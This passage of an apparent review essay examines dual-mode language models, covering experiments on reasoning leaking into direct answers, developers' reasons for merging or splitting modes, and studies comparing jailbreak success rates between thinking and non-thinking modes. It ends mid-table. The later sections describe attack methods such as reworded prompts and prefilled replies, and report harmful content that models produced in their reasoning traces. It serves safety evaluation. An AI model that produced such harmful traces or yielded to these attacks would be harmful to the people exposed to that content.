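| Reasoning model | thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
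| Dual-mode model | thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Instruct model | non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Dual-mode model | non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

Merging barely reduced performance in thinking mode. The dual-mode model came within 0.6 points of the reasoning model after training on about 44,000 reasoning examples instead of 80,000.

Non-thinking mode changed much more. The dual-mode model's direct answers were 24 points more accurate than the instruct model's, but about seven times as long. They were almost two-thirds as long as its thinking responses and contained about 60% as many of the words that signal reasoning. With thinking off, the model still did most of its reasoning, but within the answer itself.

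The dual-mode model was also trained on fewer direct answers than the instruct model, about 36,000 against 80,000, which probably made its non-thinking mode less reliable. But the instruct model produced none of the tell-tale words, and a version trained on 36,000 direct answers and no reasoning examples would have been unlikely to produce them either. The reasoning examples must therefore be the main source of the leakage. So for this one property, the comparison of the three models supports the claim that training both modes together caused the difference.

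The AIME24 results are less clear. In thinking mode, the dual-mode model scored 29.3% and the reasoning model 33.3%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. In non-thinking mode, the main table gives the dual-mode model 5% and 854 tokens, the same figures an appendix gives for a different model trained on 140,000 examples. Another appendix table, whose other figures match this dual-mode model, gives 23.3% and 5,744 tokens. These figures fit the MATH500 results much better, and the ones in the main table look like a copying error. If so, the dual-mode model's direct answers on AIME24 were about 5,160 tokens longer than the instruct model's, rather than 271.

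### Four training choices

The same researchers then varied four factors to look for ways to reduce leakage. They fine-tuned two instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics questions with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and direct answers from the NuminaMath collection.

The first was the amount of data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 140,000 examples, the Qwen model's direct answers on MATH500 shrank from 2,214 tokens to 776, close to the 609 it had used before this training. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 60.1% to 63.9%. On GPQA, however, its direct answers still averaged 4,583 tokens with the largest training set, compared with 977 before training. All the training questions were mathematical, so the model may have learned to be brief mainly on mathematics. The Llama model's direct answers on GPQA shortened to 987 tokens with 80,000 examples, then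 lengthened to 3,353 with 140,000.

The second choice was whether to use the same questions for both modes. With 40,000 examples, the Qwen model averaged 1,438 tokens when each question appeared with both a reasoned and a direct answer (paired data), and 943 when the reasoned and direct answers were to different questions (unpaired data). Accuracy was about 62% either way. But with 20,000 and 80,000 examples, the model trained on unpaired data was 6 to 7 points less accurate. For the Llama model, pairing made almost no difference to length on MATH500. Unpaired data covers about twice as many questions for the same number of examples, so the extra variety may have shortened the Qwen model's output more than the lack of pairing did.

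The third was the share of direct answers. With the total fixed at 80,000 examples, moving from an even mixture to two direct answers for every reasoning example shortened the Qwen model's direct answers from 1,086 tokens to 761. Thinking accuracy declined in the researchers' figures, although they describe it as largely unaffected. The decline was clearest on AIME24, where the Qwen model's thinking accuracy fell from 31.3% with two reasoning examples per direct answer to 20.6% with one reasoning example per four direct answers.

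As with the trio, the cause could be harm from the direct answers or a smaller number of reasoning examples. Combining these results with those on the amount of data helps separate the two explanations. The example counts below are approximate.

| Reasoning examples | Direct answers | Llama, thinking, MATH500 | Qwen, thinking, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 9,000 | 69.1% | 18.3% |
| 16,000 | 64,000 | 69.6% | 20.6% |
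| 22,000 | 18,000 | 73.4% | 19.3% |
| 27,000 | 53,000 | 74.3% | 25.0% |
| 44,000 | 36,000 | 78.1% | 27.7% |
| 53,000 | 27,000 | 78.0% | 31.3% |
| 78,000 | 62,000 | 82.0% | 36.0% |

Thinking accuracy rises fairly steadily with the number of reasoning examples, regardless of how many direct answers are in the training data. The models trained on 64,000 direct answers and 16,000 reasoning examples score about as well as we would expect from the reasoning examples alone. In these experiments, direct answers seem to have harmed thinking mode little, except by taking up training time that could have gone to reasoning examples.

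The fourth choice was the order of training. The researchers compared shuffling all the examples together with a two-phase schedule that starts with reasoning examples alone and then uses the mixture, much as Qwen3's developers did. With 20,000 examples, the two-phase schedule shortened the Qwen model's direct answers on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870 but lowered their accuracy from 60.1% to 47.3%. The Qwen model gave shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy only when trained on 140,000 examples, and even then the Llama model lost 7 points.

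The researchers recommend combining the two-phase schedule with 140,000 paired examples. They chose paired data despite their own finding because using each question twice gave them a larger training set. Compared with training on 80,000 shuffled examples, this recipe shortened the Qwen model's direct answers on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. About 310 tokens of the reduction came from the extra data and 190 from the schedule.

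The recipe's results are less impressive when compared with those of the model it started from, which scored 75.4% with 641 tokens. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the recipe halved the length of direct answers but reduced their accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%. Much of the accuracy that direct answers had gained from merging apparently depended on the leaked reasoning.

### The interference hypothesis

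Wang and colleagues propose an "interference hypothesis" to explain why two training phases produce shorter answers. Reasoning examples are long and change the weights a lot, so in a shuffled mixture they dominate training and keep the model from learning to be concise. If a reasoning phase comes first, the model already knows how to reason when it starts training on the mixture and only has to learn when to do it. They call this a plausible interpretation and say they have not tested it with a dedicated experiment.

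*Path-Lock Expert* derives the condition under which such harm would occur. Let g₀ be the gradient of the loss on direct answers, meaning the direction in the weights along which that loss rises fastest, and let g₁ be the same for reasoning examples. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two kinds of example and η is the step size, one step of training changes the loss on direct answers by approximately

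−η(π₀‖g₀‖² + π₁ g₀·g₁)

The step makes direct answers worse if g₀·g₁ < −(π₀/π₁)‖g₀‖², that is, if the two gradients are sufficiently opposed. With equal shares and gradients of equal size, this can't happen, because even exactly opposite gradients would only cancel out. If the shares are equal but the reasoning gradient is three times as large, direct answers get worse whenever the angle between the gradients is above about 109 degrees. This fits the idea that reasoning examples do harm because their gradients are larger. But Wang and colleagues publish no measured gradients, so we don't know how often training meets the condition.

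Rewards can create a different conflict during reinforcement learning. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, point out that when a short response and a long one both reach the right answer, a bonus for short responses leads GRPO to make the long one less likely. Their method applies the bonus only to the first token, which selects the mode. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 62.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.9–61.7% for three other efficiency methods that used slightly more tokens. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the damage to reasoning comes from how developers write the reward rather than from sharing weights.

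### When direct answers increase and reasoning stays fixed

Holding the number of reasoning examples constant gives a cleaner test of whether direct answers harm reasoning. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) used 1,500 reasoning examples on olympiad-level problems and added between 375 and 6,000 direct answers to school word problems from GSM8K. They tested seven ratios of reasoning examples to direct answers, from 4:1 to 1:4, and three training orders for each: reasoning first, direct answers first, and the two interleaved. They ran every combination three times and tested each mode on 375 problems of the kind used to train it.

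Averaged over the three orders, accuracy in thinking mode was 22.4% with the fewest direct answers, 19.2% with equal numbers and 19.9% with the most. Across all the combinations, higher accuracy in one mode tended to go with lower accuracy in the other (correlation −0.58), and the variation in one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Direct answers also became longer as the share of reasoning examples grew, which looks like leakage.

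The effect is small, since 2.5 points is about nine problems out of 375. It is also hard to attribute to merging. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, already had both modes, and Cao and colleagues adjusted it with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They did not include a version with no direct answers. Adding direct answers also meant more training overall, and training on any large set of school problems might have made the model worse at olympiad problems.

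The token limit may have lowered the scores. The researchers had picked olympiad problems that a much larger model almost always solves, yet Qwen3-4B solved only about a fifth of them. They cut off every response at 5,120 tokens, and Qwen3-4B needs more than twice that on AIME24, so many of its failures may be unfinished attempts. At the 1:1 ratio, all three orders still improved thinking accuracy over the untouched model, so the direct answers only reduced the gain.

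Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, trained Qwen3 models further on reasoning examples alone and then tested them in non-thinking mode. For Qwen3-8B, the share of AIME24 problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 50.0% to 76.6%. Training on the same data with the reasoning traces removed did not help on MATH500, so the improvement came from the traces.

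They argue that the model had learned to reason internally and leave the steps out. On AIME24, leakage explains the result at least as well, because the direct answers grew from 3,581 tokens to 7,961. The GSM8K result supports their view better, because accuracy rose from 89.9% to 93.0% while the answers stayed at about 240 tokens.

When Wu and colleagues mixed direct answers back in, the AIME24 answers shrank to 1,642 tokens and accuracy fell to 43.3%, below its starting point. Even a 1% share of direct answers lowered accuracy noticeably. Evidently, a small share can have a large effect on a model that already has both modes, which may be why 3% was enough for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

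### Why the studies recommend different recipes

These studies seem to disagree on the order of training. The 2025 study favours reasoning first, while Cao and colleagues found that interleaving gave the best average accuracy. This is partly because their reasoning-first schedules differ: the 2025 study's two-phase schedule ends with a mixture of both kinds of example, while Cao and colleagues' ends with only direct answers.

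Most of the remaining disagreement disappears when the two studies are compared on the same measure. Direct answers were shorter in both when reasoning came first in training. In Cao and colleagues' study, their length averaged 280 with reasoning first, 287 with interleaving and 295 with reasoning last. Direct answers were more accurate in both studies when training mixed the two modes. In the 2025 study, shuffled training beat two-phase training on MATH500 at all four data sizes and for both model families. The best schedule may therefore depend on whether a developer cares more about short answers or correct ones.

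The disagreement about pairing arises partly because the sources measured different outcomes. SK Telecom reports that paired data helped A.X K2 obey the mode switch, while the 2025 study found that direct answers were shorter without pairing. Both results can be true, because a model can obey the switch and still be wordy. SK Telecom also gives no results for a version of A.X K2 trained without paired data.

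The variety of the training data probably matters more. SK Telecom wanted to stop the model from inferring its mode from the topic, because its earlier data, used for A.X K1, split topics unevenly between the modes. *A.X K1 Technical Report* lists 888,000 general examples in the direct-answer set (about 31%) but only 107,000 in the reasoning set (about 2%). For code in Korean, it lists 1,000 direct answers and 270,000 reasoning examples. In the 2025 study, every question was mathematical, so the topic did not indicate the mode and pairing was not needed to prevent that inference.

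Studies of weight averaging agree more closely. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that averaging a reasoning version and a direct-answer version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, collapsed the two modes into one behaviour. Ordinary training on a mixture of reasoning and direct-answer data kept the modes separate. Training each version on its own mixture of the two kinds of data before averaging gave a better balance of length and accuracy than either method. The collapse is consistent with the confusion SK Telecom saw when it averaged two models to make A.X K1.

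### Giving each mode its own part of the network

If sharing weights causes the trouble, a developer could share fewer of them. Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result at each position. Path-Lock Expert gives every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, and the modes share everything else.

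The last /think or /no_think flag in the prompt determines whether the model uses its thinking or non-thinking feed-forward parts for the whole response. In training, both direct answers and reasoning examples change the shared weights, but each changes only its own mode's feed-forward parts. The finished model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as an ordinary one, though each response uses no more parameters than it would in an ordinary model. The design is partway between one dual-mode model and two separate models.

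Separate weights for the two modes could reduce loss, as a simple example shows. Suppose one weight would ideally be 0 for direct answers and 1 for reasoning, each mode's loss is half the squared distance from its ideal value, and the two kinds of example are equally common. A shared weight settles at 0.5, giving each mode a loss of 0.125. With separate weights, both losses are zero. If the ideal values are the same, separate weights don't reduce the loss.

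Wang and colleagues tested the design on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 27,000 examples of each kind, and compared it with the 2025 two-phase recipe on an ordinary network. On AIME24, non-thinking accuracy was 44.7% with the design and 35.3% with the recipe, while thinking accuracy was about the same (61.3% and 60.0%). Non-thinking answers averaged 4,101 tokens instead of 8,665, and contained 0.35 reflective words instead of 6.0. On MATH500 and GPQA, non-thinking answers were also shorter, but no more accurate.

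The reported gain for Qwen2.5-7B is larger, from 3.3% to 26.0% on AIME24, but harder to interpret. The comparison model's MATH500 figures are identical to those in the 2025 study, which suggests the researchers reused an older model instead of training a new one on the same data.

They also trained single-mode models from Qwen3-4B-Base on matched data, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA |
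|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 80.5% | 22.0% | 30.3% |
| Path-Lock, thinking | 82.4% | 21.3% | 34.0% |
| Instruct model | 64.3% | 4.7% | 31.0% |
| Path-Lock, non-thinking | 64.5% | 3.3% | 34.0% |
| Average of the two single-mode models' weights | 66.5% | 9.3% | 32.9% |

Each Path-Lock mode performs much like the corresponding single-mode model. On MATH500, Path-Lock's direct answers are almost as short as the instruct model's, at 368 tokens against 358. Merging raised the accuracy of direct answers by 24 points in the earlier trio, but that gain is absent in Path-Lock, where the modes are largely separated. The two experiments used different base models and data, but we would expect this difference if most of the gain came from leaked reasoning.

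The comparison doesn't include an ordinary dual-mode model trained from the same base on the same data, so it shows that little interference remains in Path-Lock but not how much Path-Lock removed. Some leakage also gets through the shared attention parts. After the same kind of training, models that started with a stronger tendency to reason leaked more.

In one test, the training data mattered at least as much as the architecture. Replacing the direct answers in the training set with more condensed ones cut non-thinking accuracy on AIME24 from 40.0% to 3.3%. Even a well-separated non-thinking mode seems to need to write out some steps to solve hard problems.

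### From mathematics to robustness

Outside mathematics and science, these studies offer little evidence about reliability. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 2025 recipe's direct answers were 8 to 12.5 points less accurate than those of the instruct baselines in three model families. In thinking mode, the dual-mode Qwen model scored 61.5%, compared with 42.8% for the reasoning model. Merging could have caused either difference, but so could fine-tuning on mathematics alone.

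None of these experiments measured resistance to attack or the ability to ignore planted instructions. They show that training one mode can change the other, so it could also affect refusals, but they don't show that it does. Leakage also complicates safety tests that compare the modes. If a model still reasons with thinking turned off, such a test may understate the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

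## Why developers merged, split and re-merged the modes

Alibaba put both modes into one model in April 2025, separated them that July, and later combined them again. This section looks at the reasons developers have given for such changes. If one had split its models because the merged ones were easier to attack, that would be important evidence about robustness.

### The practical case for one model

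The simplest reason for merging is convenience. Before Qwen3, someone who wanted both quick and reasoned answers from Alibaba's models had to switch between Qwen2.5 and QwQ. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* presents the merged model as a way to avoid this switching.

Running one model can also take less hardware than running two. VentureBeat (2025) puts the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B at about 500 GB in 16-bit format, which takes eight of Nvidia's H100 processors to run. A company that wanted both behaviours from two separate models of this size would need sixteen. The saving matters most to a company with little traffic, since a large provider already runs many copies and can divide them between two models at little extra cost.

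A second model would also have to process a conversation from the beginning, because it can't use the intermediate results the first model stored for the earlier text. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this as a reason for having the main model do small jobs, such as writing a title for the chat, that developers usually give to a separate small model. A merged model should avoid the same repeated work when a user turns thinking on halfway through a long conversation, as long as the switch leaves the earlier text unchanged.

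Merging also lets users decide how much to spend on each question. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced a model with an ordinary mode, an extended thinking mode, and a thinking budget that developers could set up to 128,000 tokens. Output tokens, including thinking, cost $15 per million in both modes. A 500-token answer cost 0.75 cents on its own and 15.75 cents after 10,000 tokens of thinking, or 21 times as much. IBM's *Think smart, not hard* makes the same case for merged models in general, and IBM gave its Granite models a similar switch between modes.

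Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, compared the two modes on a personal computer by asking Qwen3.8-27B to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the default effort level, the model used 22,276 tokens on reasoning and took 21 minutes. With thinking off, it took a little over two minutes. The picture made with thinking on was much better, but Willison did not think it was worth the wait.

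However, less thinking does not always save money. Qwen warns that in long agent tasks, low effort can lead to more failures and retries, which may increase total time and token use.

### Anthropic's case for integration

Anthropic also argued more generally that reasoning should be "an integrated capability of frontier models rather than a separate model ...", just as people use one brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. It also said that a unified model is smoother to use and that prompts generally work similarly in both modes. Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, although VentureBeat credits Nous Research, an AI collective, with pioneering the approach.

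The comparison with the brain explains what Anthropic wanted to build, but it is not evidence that one network does both jobs better than two. Anthropic did not compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a separately trained pair of models. Comparing it with another company's reasoning model would not isolate the effect of merging, because Anthropic also put less weight on competition mathematics and more on business tasks.

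### Qwen splits its models

Qwen's first dual-mode generation was the company's main design for about three months. On 21 July 2025, Qwen released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which only answers directly. A matching Thinking model followed on 25 July (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*). Qwen had also released a smaller pair by the end of the month, and Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, described the split as a reversal of the dual-mode design from April.

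In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, Qwen said that after talking with its community and thinking it over, it had decided to stop using hybrid thinking and train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible". In its documentation, Qwen also credits "insights from further research", without identifying the research. VentureBeat's journalist adds that the merged design had sometimes behaved inconsistently, a claim that is not in Qwen's statement.

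The new models' higher benchmark scores do not show whether splitting improved quality, because Qwen made other changes at the same time, such as increasing the large model's native context length from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens.

### Lin's account of what went wrong

Junyang Lin, who had led the Qwen team, later gave a fuller explanation in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. It combines a first-hand account of Qwen's decisions with a theory of why merging is difficult. According to the website gmagazine, Lin announced his departure on 3 March 2026 and wrote about the subject afterwards as an independent researcher.

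By Lin's first-hand account, many members of the Qwen team wanted, at the start of 2025, one system with adjustable levels of reasoning. Ideally, it would also determine from the prompt how much reasoning a question needed. Lin says they "did not get everything right" when they tried to merge the modes while also improving the quality and variety of the training data. The team also saw that many business customers wanted a cheap, fast, easily steered instruct model for large batches of routine work such as rewriting, labelling and extracting data. Merging had no obvious benefit for these customers, and separating the models let Qwen's teams work on each mode's problems more cleanly.

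Suppose a company that never uses thinking mode labels a million support messages a day. If merging the modes lengthens the average response from 40 tokens to 60, the company pays for 20 million extra tokens a day.

Lin thinks training rewards opposite habits in the two modes. A good instruct model is direct and brief, follows formatting rules and responds quickly. A good reasoning model spends more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives before answering. Because these habits conflict, Lin argues, the main difficulty is the data, not whether one set of weights or one chat template can support both modes. If developers don't curate the merged data carefully, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions". The reasoning becomes noisy, bloated or indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp, less reliable and more expensive.

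Lin presumably saw internal results that informed this view, but his essay contains no measurements. Controlled experiments by Wang and colleagues support only half of his view, because merging made direct answers much longer but barely affected thinking mode. Lin still considers merging the right idea in principle and blames poor results on how developers carry it out.

Lin adds that a merged model can still feel like "two awkwardly stitched personalities". He thinks a successful merger needs a smooth range of effort levels, preferably with the model choosing among them. This is a judgement about product design, and Lin can judge other companies' mergers only by their products and public statements.

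### DeepSeek and Ling merge, and Qwen returns

A month after Qwen split its modes into separate models, DeepSeek merged its thinking and non-thinking models into one. Its API had offered two model names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner". According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), these referred to separate V3 and R1 models until 21 August 2025, when both began to refer to DeepSeek-V3.1, one for each mode. Any safety comparison that uses only these names therefore needs a date, because a test of both names covered two models in July 2025 but two modes of the same model in September.

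DeepSeek advertised V3.1 as "one model, two modes" and as a first step towards agents, but did not explain why it had merged the modes. On the model card, DeepSeek reported that thinking mode answered about as well as R1 in less time. Post-training had also changed, so merging may not explain the improvement.

DeepSeek kept both modes in V3.2 and V4. The April 2026 preview of V4 had three settings: no thinking, high effort and maximum effort. At maximum effort, the software also adds an instruction to the system prompt to be as thorough as possible. By August, DeepSeek (2026) also offered low effort for simple tasks. The settings' names can be misleading, though. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows that a request for "xhigh" effort runs at high effort on V4-Flash and at maximum on V4-Pro.

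V4's non-thinking mode saves money, but *DeepSeek-V4* also recommends it for agent frameworks that return tool results as if they were user messages. In ordinary conversations, the software discards old reasoning traces whenever a new user message arrives, so in these frameworks the model could lose its reasoning after every step.

Ant Group's AI lab, inclusionAI, also moved from separate to merged modes in its Ling models. *Ling-2.6-flash* was an instruct model, and its developers questioned whether everyday agent tasks needed the many tokens that long reasoning uses. The next version, Ling-3.0-flash, has both modes and thinks by default, but a developer can turn thinking off for any request. Doing so can address the same concern about token use, provided the direct answers stay short.

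Qwen also returned to merged models, including Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. It has not published a reason for the change, including in the two Qwen3.8 model cards. It may have found better training data or methods, or decided that maintaining two lines of models was too much work.

### Less thinking is not the same as none

Some of the newest models let users set an effort level but not turn thinking off. One is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the largest downloadable Qwen3.8 model. Qwen states that it begins every response with reasoning and offers only low, medium or extra-high effort. Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, adds a non-thinking mode and other features such as image input. Outside researchers who download the weights are therefore not testing quite the same system that Alibaba's customers use.

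The Chinese company Zhipu AI recently dropped the non-thinking mode from its GLM model family. Alibaba Cloud's *GLM*, a guide updated in March 2026, lists both modes for GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. With GLM-5.3, requests to disable thinking fail on Zhipu's own service, and the company tells developers to ask for low effort instead.

This change can produce what looks like mode leakage. On GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, a user named xu-song reported that the model still wrote phrases such as "Let me think carefully" in its visible answers with the thinking flag set to false. The reply was that GLM-5.3 has no non-thinking mode and that its template doesn't use the flag. The software running the model probably still responded to the flag and stopped separating the reasoning from the answer. A tester who didn't know that the model lacks a non-thinking mode could have recorded this as mode leakage.

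The table shows what happens in several current models when a user wants no thinking at all.

| Model | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, for each request |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (downloadable) | No, the minimum is low effort |
| Qwen3.8-Max (hosted) | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes |
| Ling-3.0-flash | Yes, for each request |
| Gemma 4 (Google's open models) | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | No, the minimum is low effort |
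| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 | No, but the model can skip thinking on simple tasks |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because Raschka's count of its effort settings doesn't show whether the lowest one turns reasoning off or only shortens it.

A working switch also doesn't prove that a developer trained the model to behave well without thinking. There is good evidence of such training for DeepSeek-V4, which had its own specialist for direct answers. Qwen provides separate sampling settings for Qwen3.8-27B's non-thinking mode, which suggests that it intends people to use the mode, but the model card doesn't describe how Qwen trained it.

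The products have partly moved towards the smooth range of effort that Lin wanted. GLM-5.3 and the largest open Qwen3.8 model offer such a range only by leaving out the option to answer without thinking, so research on dual-mode models applies less directly to them. They might still be less safe at low effort than at high effort, but testers would have to measure that separately. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights may be able to force these models to skip their reasoning traces, but that would not make them true dual-mode models.

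### Security is missing from the published reasons

In these explanations, no developer cites security as a reason for merging or splitting the modes. Qwen's reason for the split was quality. Lin also cites cost and the wish for models that are easy to steer, and Ling-2.6-flash's developers were concerned about the cost of reasoning tokens.

When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than in the previous model and described training the model to resist instructions planted by attackers. It did not attribute either to having both modes in one model. Lin warns that tools can "enlarge the attack surface", by which he means they can give a model more opportunities to cheat during training. His complaint that poorly merged models give less reliable direct answers is about ordinary work, not attacks.

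Even if Alibaba had never tested how merging affects security, it could have split Qwen's modes and later merged them again for the same published reasons. Its decisions are therefore not evidence of whether its merged models were easier to attack.

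## Safety differences between the two modes of one model

Anyone who can run a dual-mode model can measure its mode gap, the difference in attack success rate between thinking and non-thinking mode. Developers' decisions to merge or split their models don't show which mode is safer. In most of the tests below, Qwen3 models are easier to attack in thinking mode. Results for other developers' models vary, and the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the tester counts harmful text in the reasoning trace.

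Running one model with thinking on and then off is a much better controlled test than comparing two separate models. Both runs use the same weights, so neither mode can have an advantage in size, age or pretraining. But the test doesn't show whether merging weakens robustness, because both runs use merged weights.

### Ten models with two settings

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study from January 2026, measures the difference in safety between modes in ten models. The researchers tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. The ten they class as dual-mode are five Qwen3 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct and Huawei's own openPangu-Embedded-7B.

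The prompts came from five safety datasets. AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (200) and the unsafe part of XSTest (200) contain plainly worded harmful requests. SorryBench (9,236) and StrongReject (11,573) are much larger because they also contain versions of each request reworded with known attack techniques. Between them, they use 56 techniques. The researchers then repeated the tests with extra attack text, either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's reply. The whole study took 4.6 million requests.

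The researchers used Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba, to classify traces and answers separately. They ran it nine times on each text and took the majority verdict. They labeled a response unsafe if either part was, so a harmful trace made the response unsafe even when the answer was a refusal.

The study breaks down the SorryBench results for four dual-mode models. These figures include the dataset's own rewordings but none of the extra attack text.

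| Model | Thinking: unsafe trace | Thinking: unsafe answer | Thinking: either one | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Average | 10.9% | 10.8% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

The average attack success rate under the study's counting rule is 16.3% with thinking and 9.3% without, a gap of 7.0 percentage points. When only the answers are counted, the rate with thinking drops to 10.8% and the gap to 1.5 points. Nearly four-fifths of the gap therefore comes from responses with an unsafe trace but a safe answer.

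The rates of unsafe traces and unsafe answers add up to 21.7%, but only 16.3% of responses had an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer, or both. Both were therefore unsafe in about 5.4% of responses. In another 5.5% only the trace was unsafe, and in 5.4% only the answer was. About half of the unsafe answers therefore followed a trace that the classifier had rated safe.

The small average gap in answers is also a poor guide to individual models, which differ widely. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 2.7 points in Qwen3-8B, 2.8 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 6.3 in Qwen3-32B, but lowered it by 5.8 points in GLM-4.5-Air. With traces included, thinking still made GLM-4.5-Air safer, but it made Qwen3-32B about three times as likely to produce something unsafe.

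### Whether to count the trace

The relevant figure depends on who can read the trace. Anyone who downloads Qwen3-32B can read everything it writes, so harmful instructions in the trace are as available as those in the answer. A company that hides the trace from its users has more reason to care about the answers alone, as long as the trace stays hidden.

The number of harmful traces is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers report that their classifier has a slight tendency to flag reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request, even when the model then refuses. In their example, GPT-OSS-20B refuses to explain how to spread fake news. Over repeated judgments, the classifier labels its reasoning safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%.

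Taking the majority of nine votes almost eliminates this kind of error. If each vote has a 10% chance of being "unsafe", five or more of the nine will be "unsafe" in less than one case in a thousand. But voting can't correct a consistent bias. If the classifier labels a harmless trace "unsafe" 60% of the time, the majority will usually be wrong. The figures for traces are therefore probably somewhat too high, but the study doesn't measure how common such traces are, so the size of the error is unknown.

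### Differences between developers

With plain requests, the ten models tended to be less safe when thinking. With the reworded prompts in SorryBench and StrongReject, the effect of thinking varied by developer. Thinking made the Qwen3 models and openPangu less safe, but made both GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS safer.

Thinking was harmful for six models and helpful for four, but the six are not independent. Five are from one family, and Alibaba distilled three of those from larger Qwen3 models, so the three could have inherited a weakness from the larger ones. Counted by developer, thinking was harmful in models from two developers and helpful in models from three.

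OpenAI's models are also a doubtful case, because GPT-OSS has effort levels but no setting that fully turns thinking off. For the "fast" setting, the study used low effort and tried to make the model answer directly, but in one example it includes, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned anyway. The GPT-OSS results therefore compare more thinking with less. Without OpenAI, the developers are evenly split, with two on each side.

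When an attacker could write the start of the model's reply, thinking generally protected the models.

### More attacks on Qwen3

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) reports that thinking almost always made the nine models it tested easier to attack. Only six of the nine are single models with a switch between modes: four small Qwen3 models, Alibaba's hosted qwen-plus, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. The other three are pairs of different models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

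Switching modes within one model isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing these mismatched pairs. Under one automated attack on AdvBench, the success rate was 3.1% for an instruct model with 1.5 billion parameters and 86.2% for the reasoning model Yang paired it with, a gap of 83 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size, turning thinking on raised the rate from 5.6% to 33.3%, a gap of 28 points. The 83-point gap also includes the effects of whatever else DeepSeek's training changed.

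Yang tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against four attacks on AdvBench and HarmBench. A response counted as harmful only if all three judge models agreed. The results for one attack are almost identical on the two datasets, which looks like a copying error, since the prompts are different. Counting that attack once leaves 28 comparisons. The attack success rate was higher in thinking mode in 25 of them, higher in non-thinking mode in two, and tied in one. The two where non-thinking mode was higher both involved the same attack on Qwen3-1.7B.

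The smallest model was unsafe in both modes, with rates that were always 73% or higher. Qwen3-8B had low rates under most of the attacks, so the gaps between its modes are large as ratios but smaller in percentage points. Under the attack mentioned above, for example, its rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. Yang's judges also appear to have read the thinking traces, because Yang attributes the poor results of an alternative keyword-based method to words in the models' thinking. Some of the gap may therefore come from harmful traces, as in the Huawei study.

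*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B in both modes. The researchers, at Peking University, are a different group from the one that trained the matched Qwen2.5 models. They sent AdvBench's 520 requests unmodified, then applied six well-known attacks to each, producing 3,120 attacked prompts.

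On the plain requests, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate was 2.7% with thinking and 1.0% without, a difference of about nine prompts. Under attack, the rates rose to 48.0% and 24.4%. The Pangu model had a large gap even on the plain requests, at 25.0% with thinking and 0.2% without, and the attacks raised these rates to 57.9% and 15.7%.

In thinking mode, the Pangu model refused 86.2% of the plain requests, but only 75.0% of its responses were judged safe, so at least 11.2% were both refusals and unsafe. Harmful traces followed by refusals would explain this, if the judge was given the traces. But the same judge also labeled slightly more responses as refusals than as safe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes no trace, so some of the 11.2% may be judging errors. Even if all of them were, the Pangu model would still have been much less safe when thinking.

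Qwen3-8B appears in all three studies, so its results can be set side by side.

| Source | Test | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
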